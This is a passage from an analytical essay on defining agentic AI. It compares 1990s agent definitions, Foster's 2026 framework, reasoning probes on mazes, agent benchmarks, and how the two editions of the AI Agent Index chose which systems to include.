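Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. In those cases the model may have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of the maze, but a reviewer who saw only its moves would have marked it down for lacking a goal.

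### Visible and invisible steps

"Multi-step reasoning" can mean the steps a model writes out before its answer, or a series of tool calls in which each result affects the next. It can also mean planning inside the model that leaves no visible steps.

The wording of a definition can determine which systems count as agentic, perhaps unintentionally. Nvidia's definition, which Schneider quotes, says that agentic AI uses reasoning and planning to solve "complex, multi-step problems", so "multi-step" describes the problems rather than the reasoning. Schneider's own, more formal definition requires a system to "conduct and express complex reasoning". Taken literally, this would exclude a system that planned very well but did not express its reasoning.

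A system can fit one of the three meanings of multi-step reasoning without fitting the others. A chatbot that lists the steps for cancelling a subscription has written out its reasoning but made no tool calls. A coding agent with its written reasoning switched off might make forty tool calls, each in response to the previous result. A game-playing network might look several moves ahead internally and output a single move.

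In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) rate reasoning on a four-level scale: giving "one-shot" answers, dividing up a task, reflecting on interim results, and modelling what others believe. They gave Microsoft's Copilot Agents the lowest level, although they ran continuously and used tools. OpenAI's Deep Research, which gathers and summarises information from the web, got the third level for reasoning but zero for interactivity, because it could not act on its environment. A reviewer who looked only for a sequence of actions might have rated Copilot Agents much higher.

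The maze experiments provide evidence of invisible planning. Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to write its reasoning, and trained another probe to predict its next ten moves. The probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1%. After the model had written its reasoning, the probe predicted the first move better (66.5%) but long sequences slightly worse.

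A powerful enough probe might solve the maze itself, so the researchers made theirs predict all the moves at once and checked that larger probes did not consistently do better. Some doubt remains, partly because random guessing is a weak comparison when a route through a maze often continues in the same direction for several moves. Also, in preliminary tests, altering the model's internal representation of the maze at a single layer did not change its moves, so a probe may be able to read information that the model doesn't use in that form. Still, a reviewer can't conclude that a model has no plan just because it doesn't write out its steps.

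A reviewer would test for each meaning differently. For written reasoning, the reviewer could alter a step and see whether the answer changes, since a model might write plausible working that had little to do with its answer. For tool calls, the reviewer could falsify a result and see whether the next call changes. Testing for internal planning requires either access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models seldom give, or a task where the best first move makes sense only in view of a later one. The locked door is a simple example, because the key is useless until the model reaches the door.

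Counting visible steps is much easier than any of this, but the count depends on how a developer has divided the work into steps. A coding agent can run ten commands in ten tool calls, or in one call that runs a script, and the computer does the same work either way. Steps can also be useless. Lassiter and Bent list a "loop rate", which is one minus the share of steps that are distinct. An agent that runs the same failing test twenty times has a loop rate of 0.95 but still counts as taking twenty steps.

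More sophisticated counts are biased toward agents that follow a reference solution. One metric in the survey, the granularity score, compares the number of steps an agent takes with the number in a reference solution, and its proposed pass mark is 0.75. An agent that needs four steps where the reference takes eight scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 and fails, even if its work is perfect. Another metric, plan adherence, is the share of steps that match a reference plan in order. An agent that swaps two steps of a four-step plan scores 0.5, even if the order doesn't matter. Such tests would disadvantage a new architecture most, because whoever wrote the reference solution probably had existing agents in mind.

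### What has to improve, and for how long

The least demanding form of self-improvement is correcting an error within a task. The next is retaining something from one task that helps with another. A stricter definition requires the system to change its own weights, the numbers set by training, and a further one requires it to help build a successor.

| System | Corrects errors within a task | Keeps lessons between tasks | Changes its own weights | Helps to build a successor |
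|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download script with a retry step | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Operator, February 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Assistant that edits its own instructions | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Model that retrains itself on its own best answers | Not necessarily | Only through its weights | Yes | No |
| Coding agent at work on a new model's training code | Yes | Depends on the scaffold | No | Yes |

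If self-improvement only means recovering from an error, almost any program qualifies. Examples include a script that retries a failed download and a coding agent that reads an error message and fixes its mistake. One metric in Lassiter and Bent's survey is the percentage of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from early errors or ambiguities by itself. This is useful for evaluating a product, but it doesn't measure whether the agent avoids the same mistake in later tasks.

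Even a careful classification can use the same term in different senses. Wissuchek and Zschech rated Operator, which used a web browser on a person's behalf, as "adaptive", the third of four levels of self-improvement. They define an adaptive system as one that updates its capabilities over time and improves through experience. Yet they report that Operator stored no data between runs, and they base the rating on its ability to correct mistakes during a session. They gave Copilot Agents, which remembered relevant details between sessions, only the second level.

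Schneider sets a higher bar, defining self-improving agentic AI by continual learning, in which an agent persistently alters its knowledge base. In practice, the agent usually edits its own instructions or saves "skills", which are task-specific instructions bundled with resources such as code. A reviewer could give an agent a series of related tasks, then repeat them with its stored notes erased after each one. If the notes make no difference, the agent has memory but has not improved. The quality of the notes also matters. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, an agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and generated the same task again in its next run.

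Few deployed agents would satisfy a definition that required changes to the weights. Schneider describes continuous weight updates as unstable and an open problem, and says that lifelong learning in agents is mostly limited to changing their instructions. The coding agent would not count as self-improving under this definition, however much it has learned about a user's project. *Emergence of Agentic AI* requires agentic systems to adapt "continuously through experiential learning" but does not specify whether notes in a file are enough. Weight changes are simple to test for by comparing the weights before and after use, but only the developer can do this for a closed model.

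The meaning chosen for "self-improvement" has a large effect on a count, even when the threshold stays the same. In the earlier "4 of 6" example, each feature had an invented probability of 0.8 in systems that belong in the class and 0.3 in systems that don't. If every system counts as self-improving, each needs only three of the other five features, so 94% of the systems that belong pass, along with 16% of those that don't. If no system counts as self-improving, each needs four of the other five, and the figures fall to 74% and 3%.

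Wissuchek and Zschech place the creation of new "descendant" models at their top level of self-improvement, which they label speculative. A modest version of this needs no new technology, since a coding agent helps build a successor whenever an AI company uses it to write training code for the next model.

It is debatable whether this is *self*-improvement, because the agent that writes the training code stays the same while the model being trained improves. The same agent would also qualify at an AI company but not in an accountant's office, so this meaning depends more on how people use a system than on the system itself. But for a regulator worried about AI speeding up its own development, it is far more relevant than whether an agent remembers a user's preferences.

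### Which features have usable benchmarks

Reviewers would agree more easily if each feature had a standard test. Lassiter and Bent surveyed the metrics and benchmarks for their five dimensions of "agenticness" and found very uneven coverage. Tool use is well covered. One benchmark, MultiCAT-Bench, has ten measures for it, including whether a model called the right tool and whether it supplied the right inputs. Several benchmarks also test resistance to attacks, such as hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent.

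There are many metrics for goal orientation, but most take the goal as given. The goal completion rate, for instance, is the percentage of tasks that an agent completes. A protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari, which Lassiter and Bent include, comes closer to measuring the other meanings of goal orientation. It grades a system from 0 to 4 on five qualities. One of these, "volition", ranges from complete dependence on prompts to sustained self-directed activity.

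The survey's metrics for multi-step reasoning mostly concern the visible record, including invalid actions, loops and departures from a reference plan. The survey also measures whether an agent uses earlier information correctly later in a task, with separate pass marks for short and long sequences, but it has no comparable measure for planning that leaves no trace.

Of the three criteria, self-improvement is the least well measured. Under "learning and adaptation", Lassiter and Bent mostly list measures of cost, planning, reliability and the accuracy of a system's confidence, none of which requires a system to improve. The measure closest to a learning score, the "adaptability delta", appears under goal-directed behaviour. It is a model's performance with a few worked examples in the prompt minus its performance without them. If the examples raise a model from 60% to 75%, the delta is 15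 points, but someone else supplied the examples, and the gain lasts only while they are in the prompt.

Lassiter and Bent acknowledge several gaps. They call for benchmarks of state awareness and memory, and for navigation metrics that work across different kinds of model. They also point out that a published scale of generality depends on how many tasks an agent has "mastered" but does not define mastery. They suggest borrowing a criterion from behavioural research, which requires a learner to reach a set level of accuracy a set number of times.

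## Feature lists from the 1990s, tested on today's systems

Several computer scientists listed the features of an agent in the 1990s, before today's language models existed. Applying their lists to a 2026 coding agent is a fair test of how well such definitions work for new technology.

### How the word entered computing

According to Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, John McCarthy came up with the idea of a software agent in the mid-1950s, and Oliver Selfridge coined the term a few years later. They imagined a system that could take a goal, carry out the necessary computer operations and ask a person for advice when it got stuck, which is a good description of a coding agent.

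The word soon acquired other meanings. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* identifies a 1973 paper on "actors", program components that exchange messages, as the earliest indexed publication. The 1973 paper describes an actor as an agent that plays its role "on cue according to a script", which is almost the opposite of what people now mean by agentic. *The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse* (1998) reports that in network management, the agent was the subordinate program on a machine that a "manager" program monitored and controlled.

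### Wooldridge and Jennings: a weak notion and a stronger one

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, quoted Carl Hewitt, a co-inventor of the actor model, as saying that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed mainstream AI. They thought the lack of an agreed answer need not matter while people were building useful things, but warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term that anyone might misuse. Three decades later, Wooldridge (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, called agentic AI one of "the most hyped areas in the most hyped technology of the century".

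Their "weak notion" of agency, which they considered fairly uncontroversial, has four properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly humans, through some kind of agent-communication language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
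- **Pro-activeness:** it does not simply respond to its environment, but takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

Under this definition, a system must have all four properties to count as an agent. Researchers still use the list, sometimes more loosely. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) states that an LLM agent "typically possesses" the four properties, which leaves open whether a system with only three would qualify.

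The "stronger notion" adds concepts that people usually apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A system qualifies if its designers built it with these concepts or if people merely think of it in those terms. The second condition is very easy to meet. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can be consistently described as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. That description is useless because everybody already understands how a switch works. But saying that a coding agent "thinks the fault is in this file" may be the quickest way to predict what it will open next. Whether such a description is useful depends on how much the observer knows, so two reviewers could disagree about the same product.

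*Active Inference* (2026) argues that AI researchers kept only the weak notion, and that some of what they abandoned, including plans and context-sensitive beliefs, may be essential. Many current lists include planning again, though usually as a function to test rather than a state of mind.

### Franklin and Graesser: four core features and five optional ones

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) reviewed about ten definitions of an agent and suggested that each grew out of the examples its author had in mind. Franklin and Graesser admitted the same of their own definition. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later.

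Their table lists nine properties. Every agent must be reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and temporally continuous. The other five (communicative, learning, mobile, flexible, and having a "character") only define subclasses, such as mobile learning agents. Since four properties are required and five are optional, 2⁵ or 32 of the 512 possible combinations qualify.

A thermostat and a bacterium are both agents under this definition. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes", and conceded that the class was probably too large to be useful. They were more concerned with excluding ordinary programs. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A spell checker run on a finished document is excluded for the same reasons,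 but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify.

### The lists applied to a coding agent

| Feature | Status in the 1990s lists | A coding agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | Both require it | Yes, while it is running |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Both require it | Yes |
| Autonomy | Both require it | Depends on the settings |
| Initiative | Wooldridge and Jennings require it | Mostly limited to schedules and triggers |
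| Communication | Wooldridge and Jennings require it; optional for Franklin and Graesser | Yes, in ordinary language |
| Temporal continuity | Franklin and Graesser require it | Only if saved state counts |
| Learning | Optional for Franklin and Graesser | Through saved notes |
| Unscripted actions | Optional for Franklin and Graesser | Yes |
| Mobility | Neither requires it | Not in the 1990s sense |
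| Character | Optional for Franklin and Graesser | A conversational manner, at most |

A coding agent readily meets the criteria of reactivity and having goals, since it responds to failing tests and tries to make them pass. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which applies the 1995 criteria to language-model agents in general, also finds that they can be reactive. It expresses more doubt about whether they have "genuine autonomy", because they rely on prompts and can behave unpredictably.

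The objection about prompts seems weak. Wooldridge and Jennings ruled out direct intervention but not instructions, and their examples included a digital assistant that worked for a user. A better reason for doubt is that a coding agent in manual mode needs approval for each edit, though the scheduled tasks that Anthropic runs in its cloud never stop for approval.

Social ability needs more reinterpretation. Researchers in the 1990s expected agents to exchange messages in specially designed languages, but coding agents mostly use plain English. Claude Code can run a team of sessions that message one another, though Anthropic calls this experimental and leaves it off by default. Most coding agents therefore meet the 1995 requirement only because interaction with humans also counts.

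Wooldridge and Jennings both still think that interaction between agents matters. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), which Wooldridge co-wrote, argues that language models have no native social behaviour, according to a summary in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026). In *The Age of AI Societies*, Jennings (2026) calls single-agent AI "the exception" and expects the next breakthrough to come from societies of agents. That may prove right, but a coding agent that communicates only with its user already does a lot of useful work, so Franklin and Graesser's decision to make communication optional fits today's systems better than requiring it.

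### Initiative

Pro-activeness meant both pursuing a goal and taking the initiative. Coding agents clearly pursue goals. To illustrate initiative, Wooldridge and Jennings imagined an assistant that interrupts its user to report that a conference has accepted a paper, then starts looking into travel arrangements without being asked.

In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) compared five deployed coding agents with a similar standard. Their ideal agent watches events continuously, speaks up only when the likely benefit outweighs the disruption to the developer, and learns from the developer's responses. None of the five met the standard. One ran only when a developer started it, and four ran on schedules or predefined triggers. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives a typical example, a task that fetches the top bug report at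 2 a.m. every day and attempts a fix. Bui and Evangelopoulos relied on public documents, so a product may do more than its maker has described. Even so, a person evidently decides in advance when most of these agents start work.

On a strict reading, the coding agent fails the 1995 definition. Later writers have avoided this result by dropping initiative from the meaning of "proactivity". *AI Agentic Programming* (2025) describes it as "the pursuit of long-term goals", a description a coding agent can meet without starting anything by itself. Franklin and Graesser had the same difficulty. Their table explains "goal-oriented" as not simply acting in response to the environment, yet they accepted the thermostat as an agent, even though it only responds to its environment.

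A minimum-count rule requiring any three of the 1995 definition's four properties would have helped here by including the coding agent, even on the strict reading of pro-activeness. But on the looser reading that later writers prefer, it would also include the thermostat, which has autonomy, reactivity and a goal. The original rule excludes the thermostat because it lacks social ability.

### Continuous existence

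Franklin and Graesser's table describes a temporally continuous agent as "a continuously running process". The model inside a coding agent runs only when the scaffold calls it. Anthropic explains that each new Claude Code session also starts without the previous conversation, so the product looks rather like a payroll program that waits for its next call.

Other details in the 1996 paper favour a looser interpretation. Franklin and Graesser counted a program called Sumpy as an agent. It compressed and backed up files, and paused when the computer was busy. They also wrote that a software agent, once started, typically runs until it decides to stop, which fits a single coding session well.

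Only stored information continues between sessions. Claude Code saves every message and tool result to a file, which lets a user resume an old session or fork it into two. It can also keep notes for later sessions. If saved state is enough, a coding agent is continuous in roughly the way that a novelist who stops for the night is still writing the same book. But forking a session produces two agents with the same past, and the 1996 definition doesn't help decide which is the original.

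Scheduled tasks are even harder to classify. When Franklin and Graesser discussed a looser definition from IBM, they asked about the payroll program, "What if it called itself on a certain day of the month?" A nightly coding task does almost exactly this, and each run in Anthropic's cloud starts with a fresh copy of the code. A reviewer would have to decide whether the agent is the whole series of runs or a single run, which may last only a few minutes.

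### Mobility, and the importance of being unscripted

In the 1990s some researchers expected agents to leave their owner's computer, explore other machines and return with data. Wooldridge and Jennings listed mobility among the attributes that people sometimes discussed, and some definitions required it. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) still used mobility as one way to classify agents.

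Coding agents rarely need to move between machines, because they can send a request to a distant machine and read the reply. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, the code moves to the agent. Mobility was a way to reach information, and fast networks provided an easier one. If Franklin and Graesser had required all nine of their properties, mobility alone would have excluded most of today's coding agents. But a regulator worried about systems that copy themselves beyond their developer's control would still have good reason to test for it.

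"Flexible," by contrast, has become more informative than any of the four features Franklin and Graesser made compulsory in 1996, all of which a thermostat has. They defined it as having actions that "are not scripted" and made it optional. It is now probably the best way to distinguish a coding agent from ordinary automation, and it is close to Anthropic's test of whether the model directs its own process.

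### Four properties again, in October 2026

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) also starts with four properties. It describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and operating in open environments, where nobody has fully modelled in advance what the system will encounter or what effects its actions will have. Foster acknowledges that each property has precedents, since long-running services persist and planning programs pursue goals, but the combination of all four in one general-purpose system is new.

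| Foster's property | Nearest feature in the 1990s | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Temporal continuity | An agent may count as "running" while it waits |
| Autonomy | Autonomy and initiative | The system decides when to act |
| Goal-direction | Goal-directed behaviour | Goals may be vague or conflicting |
| Open environment | Reactivity | The system must also work out what its tools and observations mean |

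Even the combination of all four properties is not enough. Foster anticipates the objection that older systems, including spacecraft and automated traders, have some or all of them, and replies that these systems mostly follow policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) fixed in advance. A modern agent generates its policy while it runs, from its goal, observations, memory and available tools. Foster's working definition therefore has four components: a goal specification *G*, a policy generator Π, memory *M* and an interface to the environment *E*. It excludes a language model with no memory, a robot that follows a set path, and a Kubernetes operator, which is a program that keeps a group of servers in a specified state. It also excludes the thermostat, because its policy never changes.

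The four properties don't quite match the four components of Foster's working definition. Foster describes autonomous systems as ones that decide when to act, which most of the coding agents in Bui and Evangelopoulos's comparison do only in a limited sense. But none of the components requires this. A coding agent with saved notes meets the definition because it keeps context across conversations, chooses its actions dynamically in pursuit of a user's objective, and adapts to feedback.

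The policy generator also has a fuzzy boundary. Foster treats the difference between fixed and generated policies as a continuum, with planning programs near the agentic end. NASA's Remote Agent made its own plans for a spacecraft in the late 1990s, but Foster sets it apart because engineers had first given it an explicit model of its possible states and actions. That distinction suits a paper about how computer science should organise its concepts, but it could cause problems in a safety law. Foster cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated traders made a stock market collapse worse, as a precedent for the harm that interacting agents can do. Those traders followed strategies written by people, so the definition would probably exclude them.

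### Why some features lasted

Goals and reactivity have lasted as criteria because they describe how a system relates to its environment without specifying how it is built. Features tied to a particular way of building agents have not lasted as well. In 1995 it was reasonable to expect agents to run continuously, use a special communication language and travel between computers, but engineers found other ways to get the same results. The criterion "keeps enough information to continue a task after a pause" would have needed less reinterpretation than "is a continuously running process".

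Vague wording also helped the 1990s lists last, which is less to their credit. "Proactive" remained in use partly because writers could change its meaning without saying so. The features that lasted best also admit the most systems, so a definition made only of those features would include thermostats. A law or an index needs a narrower feature, such as unscripted action, and has to accept a greater risk that it will become outdated.

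Two well-known lists are a small and favourable sample, since people may remember them because they aged well. Some of the other definitions Franklin and Graesser reviewed aged badly. One, from 1991, required action "in the real world" and so excluded all software. In another, researchers at Apple described agents as dedicated to a specific purpose and typically much smaller than multifunction applications, which hardly fits a general coding agent.

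The test is also not entirely independent. Foster takes much of the paper's vocabulary from earlier agent research, and many of the people who now decide what to call an agent learned the word from the same tradition. A coding agent may match the old lists partly because those lists influenced which systems people call agents.

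## The AI Agent Index: two editions, two rules

The two editions of the AI Agent Index use different rules to decide which products count as agentic. The first describes the field at the end of 2024 and lists 67 systems. The second, published in February 2026, describes the field at the end of 2025 and lists 30. Stephen Casper and Noam Kolt worked on both editions, which draw on the same 2023 paper about harms from AI systems.

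### Four characteristics from 2023

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They named four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic:

- **Underspecification:** the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
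- **Directness of impact:** the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

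They deliberately treated agency as a matter of degree instead of giving a yes-or-no definition. The more of these characteristics a system has, particularly in combination, the more agency it has. In their example of a literature review, someone with a search engine has to type the queries, pick out the relevant papers and write up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself, as WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that browsed the web, could already do to some extent.

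That comparison is easy because WebGPT is clearly ahead. Chan and colleagues offer no units or weights for harder cases, such as comparing a system that plans well but needs a person to carry out its plans with one that acts directly but hardly plans. They also return to a yes-or-no answer when they discuss factory robots, which they call autonomous but without agency because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. But by the authors' own account, a robot that acts with no human in between should have at least a little agency.

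### The first edition: more agentic than ChatGPT-4o

For its first edition, *The AI Agent Index* looked for systems that show "a combination" of the four characteristics "to some significant degree". It also narrowed the fourth characteristic. The 2023 wording could cover a climate model, which makes predictions over a long horizon, while the Index's wording requires a system to construct a plan and execute it step by step.

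How many systems qualify depends heavily on how many characteristics make "a combination", as the earlier arithmetic showed. Casper's team never settled this, because they did not count. They followed a decision graph, which comes down to four questions about each named system:

1. Can it handle many different kinds of task, and is its agency "meaningfully higher" than that of ChatGPT-4o?
2. Is it a product in commercial or other consequential use? If so, it goes in.
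3. If not, is it open source, and could people use it more or less off the shelf for economically valuable tasks, competitively with other solutions? If so, it goes in.
4. If not, is there another compelling reason to track it, such as its value as a case study or its influence on the state of the art?

Only the first question is about agency. It makes the rule a graded definition whose cut-off is a product, ChatGPT-4o. According to *The AI Agent Index*, ChatGPT-4o could hold an open-ended conversation, follow customised standing instructions, and search the web and summarise the results. This standard is easier to picture than "some significant degree", but outsiders can't easily check a verdict because none of the 33 fields of information on each system is a score for agency. The graph also doesn't show whether a system that is better than ChatGPT-4o at planning but equal to it on everything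 else is "meaningfully" more agentic.

The first question requires a system to be capable of varied tasks, however agentic it is. This requirement is not among the 2023 characteristics. The team therefore left out MentatBot, Engine and Globant's Code-Fixer Agent, which only propose solutions to requests in a code repository. Yet the paper's example of a software agent is SWE-agent, an academic system best known for doing much the same thing. SWE-agent may be more adaptable than the other three, but the distinction is narrow, and it matters because 25 of the 67 systems specialise in software engineering.

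The team judged Taskade, Talkdesk and IBM's WatsonX to be no more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. It excluded AutoGPT, one of the best-known early attempts at a language-model agent, as a development framework without a qualifying flagship system. ReAct, a 2022 system in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, failed the third question. The paper says that open-source systems in this group were often too old or too narrow to compete, a judgement about usefulness rather than agency.

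The fourth question let the team admit systems that did not strictly fit. They used this discretion only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's o3. Mariner operated a web browser, so it was a natural candidate apart from its limited availability. The inclusion of o3 is odder, because it is a reasoning model and the edition's stated policy was to leave out language models themselves. The edition also cites o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, for its category of "universal" agents. The team apparently thought that strong reasoning could make up for little direct impact on the world, which the phrase "a combination" allows.

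### The second edition: all four, with thresholds

Staufer and colleagues replaced the comparison with four criteria, and a system must meet all of them. The criteria draw on the 2023 characteristics and on later papers by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and by Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

| Criterion | Working threshold | Nearest 2023 characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least level 2 of 5 | Directness of impact |
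| Goal complexity | Reliably makes at least three autonomous tool calls; accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions | Goal-directedness, long-term planning and underspecification |
| Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer; chooses its own tools | Directness of impact |
| Generality | No number; must handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks | Underspecification |

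The autonomy levels run from 1, where the user makes the decisions, to 5, where the user can only watch. At level 2, the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together. Staufer and colleagues also describe their minimum as a system that can do "the majority of tasks independently", which sounds more demanding than sharing the work. They rate Claude Code from level 1 to level 4, depending on its mode. They rate ordinary conversation with a chatbot at level 1, but "deep research" in the same product at level 3 or above. The Index includes such products, so a system evidently qualifies if its more autonomous modes do.

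Write access means the system can change things on a computer as well as read them. It turns the broad idea of affecting the world into something a reviewer can look up in a product's documentation. The goal-complexity threshold matches the idea it is meant to measure much less closely. The paper's example of a complex goal is "make money", which is far more ambitious than anything three tool calls would demonstrate.

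The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page for this edition still describes agents as systems that show "a combination" of the four properties, and says only later that a system must have all four. Someone who quoted only that description would misstate the rule.

A system that meets the agency criteria must then meet one of the impact criteria: public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth $1 billion, or a developer in a grouping such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It must also meet all three practicality criteria: the public can access it, it works with minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise, and it is general-purpose.

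"General purpose" is a stricter criterion than "generality". A legal agent that finds cases and drafts contracts could pass on generality because it is versatile across related tasks, but it fails the general-purpose criterion because all its tasks are legal. Claude Code passes because it can do other kinds of work by writing code. The AI Agent Index also includes OpenAI's Codex, another coding tool, which has similar scope because it can act on files and the command line.

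### Why 67 became 30

Most of the evidence suggests that the second edition is smaller because Staufer and colleagues chose to document fewer systems in greater depth, not because more than half of the first edition's systems were not agentic enough to include. They recorded 45 fields for each system instead of 33, and in their letter to developers they gave the number of systems as "approximately 30". *The AI Agent Index* had advised future compilers to narrow their scope, for instance with a higher threshold for agency or for likely impact on society.

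The second edition names all 95 candidates but does not explain each rejection, so outsiders cannot calculate how many systems each criterion removed. The make-up of the first edition allows a rough estimate. Academic groups developed 18 of its 67 systems, while companies developed all 30 in the second. A university project has no market value and seldom belongs to an industry body, so it would usually need many searches or GitHub stars to qualify. Losing those 18 systems would account for nearly half of the 37-system drop. Another criterion excludes coding-only tools, which could remove many of the 25 systems that specialise in software. The two groups overlap, but the impact and practicality criteria could plausibly explain most of the drop without any change in what counts as agentic.

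The second list also includes systems that are not on the first. Claude Code, for example, appeared in February 2025, after the first edition's cut-off date.

Some of the changes admitted systems that the first edition had left out. That edition generally excluded tools for building agents unless they came with a qualifying system of their own. The second includes 13 enterprise platforms, among them n8n, Zapier and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and rates each by the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. The list on the website of *The AI Agent Index* also includes the ordinary ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, a year after a version of ChatGPT was the standard that agents had to exceed. IBM was newly included too, though with a more specific product, watsonx Orchestrate. These products had gained new abilities in the meantime, but the second edition's rule, which looks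 stricter on paper, still did not exclude the best-known chatbots.

To find candidates, Staufer and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for lists of significant agents, specifying that these be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". The chatbots therefore filtered systems by some notion of "agentic" before any person applied the four criteria. The team checked the results against the first edition and other lists and consulted two experts on Chinese products. Even so, the 95 candidates do not include XBOW and h2oGPTe, which the first edition's opening paragraph gives as examples of agentic products.

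### Systems from the first edition under the second rule

*The AI Agent Index* documents one system from its first edition in full, Microsoft's Magentic-One. An agent called the Orchestrator directs four others, which browse the web, handle files, write code and run it. The system can post on websites and execute commands, and its developers describe its purpose as "ad-hoc, open-ended tasks". It should pass all four agency criteria. The threshold requires a system to make tool calls "reliably", not to finish its tasks, though some might question Magentic-One's reliability because it solved only 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants.

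Magentic-One also passes on impact, since Microsoft is worth far more than $1 billion. But it fails on deployability, because users have to configure it through AutoGen, a programming package. It would therefore drop out of the Index because it is hard to set up, even though it seems clearly agentic.

SWE-agent would probably also meet the agency criterion, since it edits files and runs commands to reach a goal. It was one of the 95 candidates but did not make the final list. Its focus on code is the obvious obstacle, though it would also need enough searches or stars. Sakana's AI Scientist, which carries out research and writes papers, is not on the final list either. Staufer and colleagues presumably regard it as an agent, because they cite a peer-reviewed paper by it as a sign of how far AI agents have come. The most likely reason for its absence is its narrow purpose.

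Project Mariner, as it stood in December 2024, would not meet the second edition's public availability requirement, which excludes limited pre-releases. The first edition included it by discretion, which the second edition does not allow. This makes the second rule more consistent, but the Index can miss an important system until its developer releases it publicly.

The agency criteria matter more for OpenVLA, the first edition's example of a robotics system. OpenVLA takes a camera image and an instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. It can change its surroundings without human help, which is what the environmental interaction criterion is meant to capture. But it makes no tool calls in the usual sense and has no write access to a computer, so on a literal reading it fails the thresholds for goal complexity and environmental interaction. Failing it on goal complexity may be fair,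 because it does little to break a task into subgoals. Failing it on environmental interaction would be a mistake, caused by a threshold written with office software in mind. The same wording could also exclude future systems that act without tool calls.

### Three tool calls

The three-call threshold gives reviewers something definite to check. They might disagree about whether a system does "long-term planning", but they can see in its activity log how many tool calls it made and whether a person had to approve each one. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can run the product and count the calls.

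Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and what they could see in the products' interfaces, and ran no experiments. They don't define "reliably". If each call succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed 73% of the time. To complete three calls in 95% of attempts, a system needs a success rate of about 98.3% per call. To apply the threshold strictly, a reviewer would have to choose a success rate, a set of tasks and a number of attempts, and different choices could lead to different lists.

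The paper gives no reason for setting the minimum at three calls. One would be too few, since a chatbot that looks up the weather makes one call. Two would admit a system that runs a search and opens a result. Three calls suggest a sequence but don't guarantee one. A chatbot could pass by sending three independent searches at once. A coding agent that wrote a long script and ran it in a single call would fail, even if the script did fifty things.

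The written criterion is better than its threshold. It requires "temporally dependent decisions", meaning that earlier steps affect later ones. Requiring three calls, at least one of which depends on an earlier result, would be much closer to the criterion and nearly as easy to check from a log. A minimum of three would still be low, though, and no longer separates one serious product from another, because coding agents can make hundreds of calls for a single request.

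Ordinary chatbots reached that minimum quickly. In 2024, ChatGPT-4o could already search the web and combine the results, which may well have taken three calls for a complicated question. By the end of 2025, four mainstream chatbots had met all the criteria. The write-access requirement probably excludes more systems than the call count does, because a chatbot that only searches and summarises can make any number of calls without changing anything. ChatGPT-4o, as the first edition describes it, would fail that requirement. But some chatbots can now run code on an isolated virtual computer that disappears after the conversation, and the threshold does not specify whether editing a file there is enough.

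The first edition's standard has aged just as badly, since almost any new agent product in 2026 can do more than ChatGPT-4o could. The fixed threshold of three has one advantage, which is that people can still apply it after OpenAI has withdrawn or changed the chatbot, when they can no longer repeat the first edition's comparison.

### Why neither edition offers a definition

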